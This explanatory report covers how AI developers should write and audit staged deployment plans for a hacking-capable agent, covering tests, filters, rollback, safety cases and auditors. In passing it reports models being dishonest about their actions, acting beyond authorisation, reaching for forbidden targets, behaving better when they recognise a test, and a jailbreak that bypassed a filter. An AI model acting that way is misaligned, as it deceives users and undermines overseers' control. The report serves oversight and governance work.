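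An agent's behavior should be tested as well as its skill. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to external tools even when this might be unsafe. The example developer should report how often its agent does these things, and whether that is more often than the previous model did.

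Tests before release miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited number of staff used internally, where they saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after improving the model's alignment and monitoring. A plan should therefore list what the tests did not cover, and the developer should add to it what each stage of deployment reveals before the next one begins.

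Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific thresholds for blocking, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A deployment plan could give the share of test runs in which the agent appeared to recognise the test, so that reviewers can decide how far to trust its good behaviour.

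### Safeguards and their performance

The example developer promises a filter that catches 98% of harmful test requests, which is much better than promising "industry-leading safeguards". But the figure means little unless the developer explains who wrote the requests and whether they tried to disguise them. The developer should also report how many legitimate requests the filter blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would catch 100% of the harmful ones.

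An average can also hide a serious weakness. In a 2025 plan for its safeguards, Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field despite the safeguards. A filter could catch 98% of ordinary harmful requests and miss almost every request that uses one. The developer should report the average, the most successful attack its testers found, and how many hours they spent looking.

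Some users may be exempt from the filter. Anthropic's plan let some users have models whose output the filters did not restrict, and its current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still allows exemptions for trusted users. There is a good reason to allow them, because security firms often need the same help that a criminal would ask for. The 40 vetted organisations in the example release are obvious candidates, and if they are exempt, the 98% figure does not apply to stage 1. The developer should list the exempt users at every stage and explain what protects against misuse by them.

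The plan should also list everywhere each safeguard runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters might have performed perfectly in tests throughout that time. An auditor would have found the gap only by comparing a list of everyone with access to the models against a list of where the filters were running.

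### Stages, monitoring and rollback

For each stage, the developer should state the minimum length, the maximum number of users, the functions available, and the conditions for moving to the next stage. A commitment such as "We will expand access as our confidence grows" lets the developer expand whenever it likes. The example plan gives lengths for stages 1 and 2 but no conditions, so the developer could open the agent to the public after ten weeks even if customers had misused it throughout.

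An entry on monitoring should say what the company watches, how quickly staff respond and what they must do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for its own research, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its systems flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could check both times by reviewing past alerts or staging an incident.

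The plan should also state what share of the agent's activity the developer monitors. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a developer a reason to cover less. The plan should also state how accurate the monitor is, because monitors often read the model's written reasoning, and a model that intends to cheat may not write that intention down. To test accuracy, the developer could plant examples of misbehaviour and report how many the monitor found.

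The example developer keeps logs for 30 days, but stage 1 lasts 42. By the end of the stage it will have deleted the logs for the first 12 days, so a reviewer who then learns of an attack that happened in the first week will have no record of it. The developer could instead keep the logs until the reviewers have finished with the stage, but the logs would then contain more of the customers' confidential code for longer, and a thief could steal them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage.

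The plan's entry on rollback, which means withdrawing the model or returning to an earlier version, should name the people who can order it, state how long it will take from their order, and give the date of the last rehearsal. "We can withdraw the model if necessary" gives no time limit. Adding "within four hours" is still not enough if the plan leaves out when the four hours start, because an executive might not decide to act until a week after the first sign of trouble.

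The developer should also plan separately for stopping the model and replacing it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop its research workloads from producing output within 35 seconds of a command because it built the control into the systems that run its models rather than into each research project. The example developer could aim to stop its agent about as quickly and use the four hours to give customers an older model.

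A rollback does not undo what the model has already done. Customers may be running code it wrote, and criminals may have stolen data with its help. Staff may also have used the agent during stage 0 to produce training data for other models. The OpenAI guidelines address a similar problem in training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. A rollback entry could include the same tracing.

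### The person who approves the release

A checkable entry for release approval names one person who decides, lists the documents they must read, and identifies who else can refuse. If the plan names only "leadership", it may be hard to find out afterwards who decided. The example plan gives only a job title, chief technology officer, and that officer's own staff may have built the agent.

According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines for training have several senior managers review the safety argument for a training run, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The guidelines also make the managers in charge of the run accountable for the argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

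Several vetoes add less protection if the people who hold them have the same boss. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A plan should therefore state who each approver reports to. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all.

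Companies that have signed the EU Code must already divide responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The person who approves a deployment most resembles a risk owner, so someone else should provide assurance.

### How a safety case connects the parts

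A deployment plan can be accurate in every entry and still be dangerous, because the entries only describe the release and its safeguards. Somebody also has to argue that those safeguards are enough for the model and its users. A safety case makes this argument for a specific context, which the deployment plan describes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

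A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "giving the agent to 40 vetted organisations for six weeks will not lead to a serious cyberattack". The developer breaks this into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports each claim and why the smaller claims together establish the main one. For stage 1 of the example release, the case might look like this:

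| Claim | Evidence from the plan | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved people can use the agent | Vetting records, account limits, security audit | Stolen or shared accounts |
| Approved people cannot use it for a serious attack | Filter tests, list of exemptions | A universal jailbreak, or an exempt user with bad intentions |
| The agent will not attack anyone on its own | Tests of its behaviour, limits on its tools | The agent behaves well only when it recognises a test |
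| The developer can stop an attack in time | Monitoring times, rollback rehearsal | An attack that does its damage faster than the developer responds |

The structure shows how the entries depend on one another. The four-hour rollback supports the last claim only if a serious attack takes longer than detection and rollback combined. If the example developer needed an hour to confirm an alert, as OpenAI's procedure allows, and then four hours to withdraw the agent, an attacker would have five hours after the first warning. The developer would have to show that five hours is too short for serious damage, or stop the agent faster.

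The easiest safety case for a model is that it is too weak to cause serious harm whatever anyone does with it. The example developer cannot argue this, because its tests show that the model has dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic's scaling policy takes a similar approach to the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work. While that risk is merely plausible, the case may be simple and rely heavily on the model's limited abilities. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the case will probably need some combination of monitoring, restrictions on the model's use, and evidence that the model lacks the relevant abilities or the tendency to deceive.

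Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out its claims in this way. The first concerns what Anthropic expected of the model, given its experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. The second concerns the alignment assessment, including the conclusion that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The third is that the model could not have undermined this assessment. The second claim depends on the third, since a model that could deceive its assessors could have faked the reassuring results. A reader could easily miss this dependence if the claims were scattered through a long report on test scores.

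Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would make a structured safety argument, or safety case, before a frontier training run. The guidelines group technical safeguards under alignment, containment and monitoring. They add management steps such as pre-mortems (in which staff imagine that the project has failed and explain why), approvals, plans for pausing or rolling back a run, and a full account of the remaining risks. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, and quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

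By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Much of the September list would carry over to a deployment plan, but a developer can't rely on keeping the model in a closed environment, as it can when making a safety case for training. It has to explain why the model is safe once customers are using it for real work.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes them. The developer wants to release the model, chooses the claims and tests, and can keep looking until it finds evidence for the answer it wanted. A harm that nobody at the company thought of, or that nobody wanted to raise, does not appear in the case. thezvi worries about the reliance on lists in OpenAI's guidelines, and doubts that doing everything in them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Anthropic's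 scaling policy requires "strong" arguments without specifying the tests or safeguards behind them, and Anthropic acknowledges there that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but they thought its overall argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR could identify this omission because Anthropic had written the argument down.

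A company that wants to release a model will be biased whether or not it writes a safety case, but without one its reasoning stays in meetings where no outsider can challenge it. This is the best reply to the objection that safety cases are biased, but it works only if somebody does challenge the case. An unchallenged safety case is one-sided, like a lawyer's brief, and a regulator that only collected them might be worse off than one that had none, because they would give it a false sense of security.

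The challenge would be stronger if the developer had to attach its staff's pre-mortems and dissents to the plan, and state before testing which results would make it delay the release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

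OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's internal process does not always end in a release. But it is weak evidence that companies will stop a release they badly want. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described shelving the model as a normal business decision because it would not have been good for users. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers would love but that might also help somebody attack a power grid.

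### What companies publish now

A deployment plan can take its list of harms and its standard for safeguards from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Before deployment, a system that reaches the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A system that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. For each release, someone still has to turn "sufficiently minimize" into a figure that an auditor can check.

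Anthropic's Risk Reports contain more of the evidence and argument. Under the scaling policy, they explain how the models' capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they cover all of the company's public models, as well as internal ones that could pose significant extra risks. But they appear every three to six months, regardless of when models are released. The August 2026 report covered events only up to July 15, a month before publication, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considered a long time at the current pace.

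The example release would also fit badly into one of these reports. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the August report sets out three catastrophic threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The scaling policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no separate entry for cyberattacks either, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2. An agent that attacked systems on its own might count as misaligned, but hacking by customers who used the agent would not clearly fit any of the three threats.

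Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, so the system card is the document closest in timing to a deployment plan. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic said its system cards analyse some dimensions of risk, in particular dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI, system cards and Risk Reports both describe threats, evaluation results and safeguards. A company could copy much of this material into the plan's entries on harms, tests and safeguards.

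Companies publish much less about how access will change. None of these documents has to state who will get a particular model at each stage, how the company will vet them, how long each stage will last or how quickly the company could withdraw the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks, but these concern dangerous capabilities that emerge before the safeguards are ready. They would not cover the example developer's filter starting to fail in the third week of stage 1.

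Internal use is another gap. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and European rules in mind, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for risks from models getting around oversight. Stage 0 of the example release might therefore fall largely outside such a process, even though 500 people would be using an agent with dangerous hacking ability.

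OpenAI's November account comes closer to a staged plan. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. But OpenAI treats external deployment as a single stage, whereas the example release splits it into three, and most of the people who might misuse the agent first get access in the last two.

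Companies may well keep the missing details in internal documents. Some should stay there, including the names of certain customers and the known weaknesses of a filter, which would help an attacker. The developer can give reviewers the full plan and publish a shorter version with the stages, the limits on access and the promised rollback time.

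## Setting the stages of a release

Developers release a model in stages so that they can learn from a few users before many people have it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that suddenly distributing a system much more widely also suddenly increases what it can do in the world, and may cause unexpected harm. Smaller steps help only if each stage produces evidence about the next one and the developer can still turn back if that evidence is bad.

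### What each stage can teach

Internal use shows how a model behaves during long stretches of real work, with access to real code and passwords. The developer can read every log and ask its staff what happened. But a misbehaving agent can damage the developer's systems, so a model needs to pass a test before even this stage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, the company reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before staff began using an early version widely in February 2026. It had not done this for any earlier model.

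OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The example developer could run a similar simulation before stage 0 to find some failures without exposing a live system.

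The developer learns much less about misuse from internal use, because the 500 staff in the example release have little reason to attack anyone and know that their employer is watching. The 40 vetted organisations in stage 1 also have little reason to, but they have networks that the developer has never seen and specialists who can judge the agent's work. They can test whether the agent stays within its limits in an unfamiliar system and whether the filter blocks legitimate security work.

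A stage with vetted partners can also give everybody else time to prepare. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the software industry needed such time. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The developer should decide when to end a stage with this purpose by checking how prepared others are, for instance by the share of reported vulnerabilities that software makers have fixed, since good behaviour inside 40 organisations would not show that anyone else was ready.

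Paying customers in stage 2 include the first users the developer doesn't know, some of whom will lie about who they are. This stage tests the identity checks, the filter and the staff who respond to alerts while the developer can still limit the number of accounts. General access reveals the rarest failures and attracts the most determined attackers, but by then the developer is learning from incidents that can harm the public.

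### Which steps a developer can reverse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can undo most decisions about access, though not their effects:

| Step | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Admit more users | Close their accounts | Code and information they have saved |
| Connect the agent to the internet | Disconnect it | Anything it did online |
| Loosen the misuse filter | Tighten it again | Harmful answers it let through |
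| Let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | Delete the retrained versions | Their outputs |
| Publish the weights | Nothing works | Every copy |

To be able to reverse part of a release, a developer should work out in advance which groups of users and which functions it can cut off separately. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. A developer that can only shut down the whole service may also hesitate to act on a problem with one function.

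Publishing the weights is irreversible because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and pass on copies. Sharkey and colleagues want the location of every copy of a highly capable system's weights to be known and secured, which publication makes impossible. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time, a week before the planned launch, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not know how long the tests would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI could still delay the release for as long as testing required, but after publication it would have been unable to withdraw the weights if further tests had found a problem.

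A long record of safe use on the developer's servers is only part of the evidence needed to publish a model's weights. It shows how the model behaves with the developer's filters and monitoring in place, but people who run the model themselves can leave both out. They can also train it to stop refusing requests and connect it to any tool, including tools not yet built. Before the developer publishes the weights, testers need to remove the filters, train away the refusals and add the best available tools, as a hostile user would, and measure what the model can then do. The developer cannot collect the missing evidence later, because it cannot see what people do with their own copies.

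There are good reasons to publish some weights anyway. Researchers can study the model closely, and companies can use it without sending their data to anyone. If equally capable weights are already public, one more release may add little danger. But a developer that relies on this argument has to show before publication that the models are equally capable, including after fine-tuning.

### Writing a stage condition

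A stage condition is a test that a release must pass before the developer widens access. It needs a measure, a threshold, an observation period, a person who decides, and an event that sends the release back. The example plan has no such conditions. For the move from stage 1 to stage 2, the developer could write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Confirmed serious events, meaning that the agent enters a system without permission or a customer uses it in an attack |
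| Threshold | No serious events in at least 30,000 sessions, and no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of attempts by outside testers |
| Observation period | Six weeks on one fixed version; retraining restarts the count |
| Decision | The chief technology officer decides in writing; without a decision, access stays as it is |
| Step back | One confirmed serious event returns the agent to stage 0 within four hours |

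The developer has to define the measure before the stage begins, because after an incident, people who want the release to continue will be tempted to argue that it wasn't serious. For the same reason, somebody outside the product team should classify incidents. It also helps to count near misses, such as when monitoring stops the agent from leaving its permitted area. Near misses happen more often than serious incidents, so counting them can reveal a problem in weeks that might otherwise take years to detect.

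A threshold can be an absolute number or a comparison with an earlier model. A comparison such as "no more unauthorised actions than the previous version" is easy to check and prevents a decline from one release to the next. But it's a poor standard if the previous version was already dangerous, or if the new one is more capable and can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

The observation period has to allow for harm that takes time to appear. A company may discover a data theft months after it happened, so a session that looks harmless on the last day of stage 1 may have caused harm. The example developer could count only sessions from the first four weeks and spend the last two weeks looking for delayed reports. That would make the record more reliable but leave fewer sessions in it.

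Returning to an earlier stage of a release should be easier than advancing to the next one. The developer can require weeks of evidence and a senior executive's signature before it widens access, but let an engineer on duty narrow access after one credible alert. If the alert turns out to be false, customers lose a few hours of service.

A deployment plan should also set a condition for loosening a safeguard, because doing so widens what people can do with the model even if the list of users stays the same. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected the safeguards at launch to create more friction than it ultimately intended. A developer in that position already plans to relax its safeguards, and should write down what evidence it would need first.

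Fixed conditions can delay a useful product over a trivial incident. They also give staff a reason not to report a serious event, since one report will send the release back. The developer could allow a named executive to override a condition if the executive records the reason and the reviewers see it. A recorded override is still better than a vague condition because reviewers can tell that it happened.

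### What a clean stage proves

Suppose stage 1 ends after 30,000 sessions without a serious event. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be too low to show up in 30,000 sessions. If each session independently has a probability *p* of a serious event, the probability that *n* sessions in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

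(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 30,000 sessions with no serious events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. The example developer expects 10 million sessions a day at stage 3, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 serious events a day. The stage 1 results cannot rule this out.

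Reducing the bound to one event a day would take 30 million clean sessions. At stage 1's pace of about 714 sessions a day, collecting them would take 115 years. Stage 2 has more users. If it produced 3 million clean sessions in its four weeks, or about 107,000 a day, the developer could reduce the bound to 10 events a day. The size of stage 2 should therefore depend on what the developer needs to rule out before stage 3, as well as on how many customers are waiting.

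If one event occurs in *n* sessions, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, which for the example release means nearly 1,600 events a day at stage 3. If the monitoring detects no events but would catch only half of all serious ones, the upper bound is 6/*n*, or 2,000 a day.

The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with tempting but forbidden targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%, which is much lower than 56% but still far too high for an agent with millions of users.

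### When later users are different

The 3/*n* rule assumes that later sessions resemble earlier ones. In the example release they won't, because the developer chose the 40 organisations in stage 1 for being trustworthy and competent. Their sessions provide little evidence of what will happen when the user is a teenager who wants to break into a school's network, or a small firm that gives the agent every password it has.

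The 30,000 sessions are not independent either. If the danger depends mostly on who the customer is, the developer has in effect only 40 observations, one per customer. If none of the 40 caused a serious event, the bound is 3/40, so 7.5% of similar organisations might still cause one. To lower the bound, the developer would need to add new organisations, because more sessions from the same 40 would barely change it.

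Attackers cause a worse problem because they look for failures on purpose. An attacker who finds the right wording can trigger a flaw every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a billion sessions. Other people can then copy the wording, so the rate of harm may jump suddenly without any change to the model. The example developer's filter misses 2% of harmful test requests. If an attacker rewrites a request 100 times and each version has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

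For misuse, a stage condition should rest on how hard skilled people have tried to break the safeguards and what they achieved. Even this evidence has limits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government bodies, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected that somebody eventually would, and three days after the launch the government acted on a report of a narrower bypass.

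### Four releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted, delayed or withdrew models in 2026. They often explained what they were doing, but their accounts of these four releases include no measurable condition set in advance for widening access.

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this decision, according to the model's system card. The company therefore made the decision on a judgement outside its published rules, which left outsiders with no rule for when the restriction should end. Anthropic said its eventual goal was for users "to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", according to WaveSpeed, an AI vendor. The system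 card's account of the release decision includes no test for whether that goal has been reached.

Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic thus widened access to the model but kept its most dangerous functions restricted. It has since released Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, though security teams and life scientists can apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had evidence for the June release, including the months of work on safeguards,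 but nobody outside the company could compare that evidence with a threshold set in April.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards. On September 1, two days before launch, it published part of the order in which it would widen access. A small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI gave no date or measure for this expansion.

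The general version of GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This plan set a timetable rather than a condition for wider release, and a few days is little time to discover a rare failure, let alone investigate it. The wait still frustrated users, and Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. A written condition would help a company resist this kind of pressure, because the company could point to the evidence it was still waiting for.

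Governments can also add a stage. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, the previous generation, to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The company told the government who the partners were.

**Claude Fable 5.** On June 12, three days after the public launch, the US government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for all customers. The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

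Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same. It tested several and found that all could reproduce the exploit. This matters because a bypass adds little danger if it unlocks only what people can already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its reasoning in the directive. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

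The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and public access returned on July 1. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the Commerce Department lifted them. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26.

Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, but its accounts of the suspension cite no agreed level of severity at which access should end. It acknowledged afterwards that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the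 Amazon bypass would have scored low on at least added ability. A developer could use such scores to decide when to step back, once it had set the score that triggers action.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it before any customer had access. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

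OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the first outside stage, when stopping is least disruptive, but it did not disclose the safety threshold for release when it announced the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that The Wall Street Journal did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor. If OpenAI releases a revised version, outsiders will not be able to tell from these statements whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the threshold.

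## Who reviews the plan and what they may see

OpenAI's staff know which tests GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, and by how much. The public could rely on a reviewer instead, but only if the reviewer saw enough of the results and had no reason to be lenient. Such a reviewer is hard to find, because the people with the most access to a model work for the company that wants to sell it, and those with the fewest ties to the company usually see only what it chooses to show them.

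### Four kinds of reviewer

A developer can give its deployment plan to its own auditors, hire a third-party auditor, let an outsider work inside the company as an embedded evaluator, or open the model to government testers.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Clearance to see secrets | Cost and payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Knows the company's systems; may lack AI safety specialists | Weak, though better with a direct line to the board | Can already see most company secrets | Salaries and staff time; the company pays |
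| Third-party auditor | Specialist skills and experience of several companies | Better, but the company usually picks the auditor | Needs the company's consent for each kind of access | A fee for each audit; the company usually pays |
| Embedded evaluator | Specialist skills and growing knowledge of one company | Depends on the contract | Broad and continuing, within limits the company sets | High, because the work is continuous; the company usually pays |
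| Government tester | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking | Independent of the company but not of politics | May see state secrets; needs the company's consent in a voluntary scheme | Public staff and equipment; taxpayers usually pay |

Internal auditors are the easiest to give access to, because they already work under the company's security rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. The team could audit the model, the systems around it, or the company's decision-making. Auditing the model needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and the findings go out of date quickly as new jailbreaks appear. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work on surrounding systems such as logging, access controls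 and monitoring. Auditing decision-making costs least, and its findings last longest.

In the example release, an internal auditor could easily check whether the chief technology officer really approves each stage and whether the developer keeps its logs for 30 days. Re-running the tests behind the filter's 98% figure would take more work, and the auditor would have to repeat them whenever a new attack appeared. But internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, and a direct line to the board helps only if the board wants to hear bad news. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor on staff handles the most sensitive material and outside specialists supply the missing skills.

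A good third-party auditor has seen how several companies test and protect their models, and can tell when one of them has fallen behind. The main weakness is that the auditor wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, and would standardise the terms of audits so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies, that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

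None of this changes who pays the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. For instance, a regulator could charge every large developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. The auditors would then have less reason to please developers, but the regulator would need to know which auditors were competent.

An embedded evaluator can watch a plan change. In the example release, an evaluator who was there throughout stage 1 knows which incidents staff argued about and how they decided to classify them, while a visitor who arrives afterwards sees only the final records. But the company can end the arrangement, and an evaluator who has spent a year with the same colleagues may start to share their views. In *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged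 access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

Government testers don't depend on developers for business. They may also know things that a private auditor may not, such as which of a model's answers about a weapon are correct and not already public. Government bodies were among the testers who attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But the government has interests of its own and may not explain what it does. The Trump administration told a few technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Firms that were not briefed may not take part because they know too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Proposals to make government review compulsory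 also raise the question of whether a release should have to wait for it.

The example developer could divide the work among three groups. Its internal auditors could check logs and approvals throughout the release. A third-party auditor could repeat the tests of the filter and the agent's behaviour before stage 1. Government testers could judge how much the agent's hacking skill would add to what criminals can already do.

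### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to pay for a third-party audit every year. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, and the audits cover developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks, National Law Review reports. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the public gets a redacted summary.

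The audit covers a company's safety framework, so it would cover a deployment plan only where the framework governs releases. It is also too infrequent to guide a deployment. Suppose the example developer finishes its yearly audit in January and admits its first outside customers on February 1. The agent would be available to everybody by mid-April, about nine months before the next audit began. If the developer had broken its framework in stage 1, the auditor could report it then, but too late to affect stage 2.

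A yearly audit could still improve later plans. If the auditor found that the developer had classified incidents carelessly, the state would have reason to distrust the next set of stage results. The developer can't hide the audit's findings from the authorities, because they receive the full report.

### California's registered and credentialed auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on auditors, neither of which requires anyone to hire an auditor. Under the first, AB 1405, anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" will first have to register with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

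Some deployment auditors would probably have to register. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an auditor who checked a plan against the developer's framework would be assessing compliance with state law. An auditor who considered only whether the release was safe enough might not have to register, because no California law sets that standard.

Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial or other interest, apart from a reasonable fee for the audit, that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text bars the individuals conducting an audit from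 seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, so they may apply as soon as it ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and companies.

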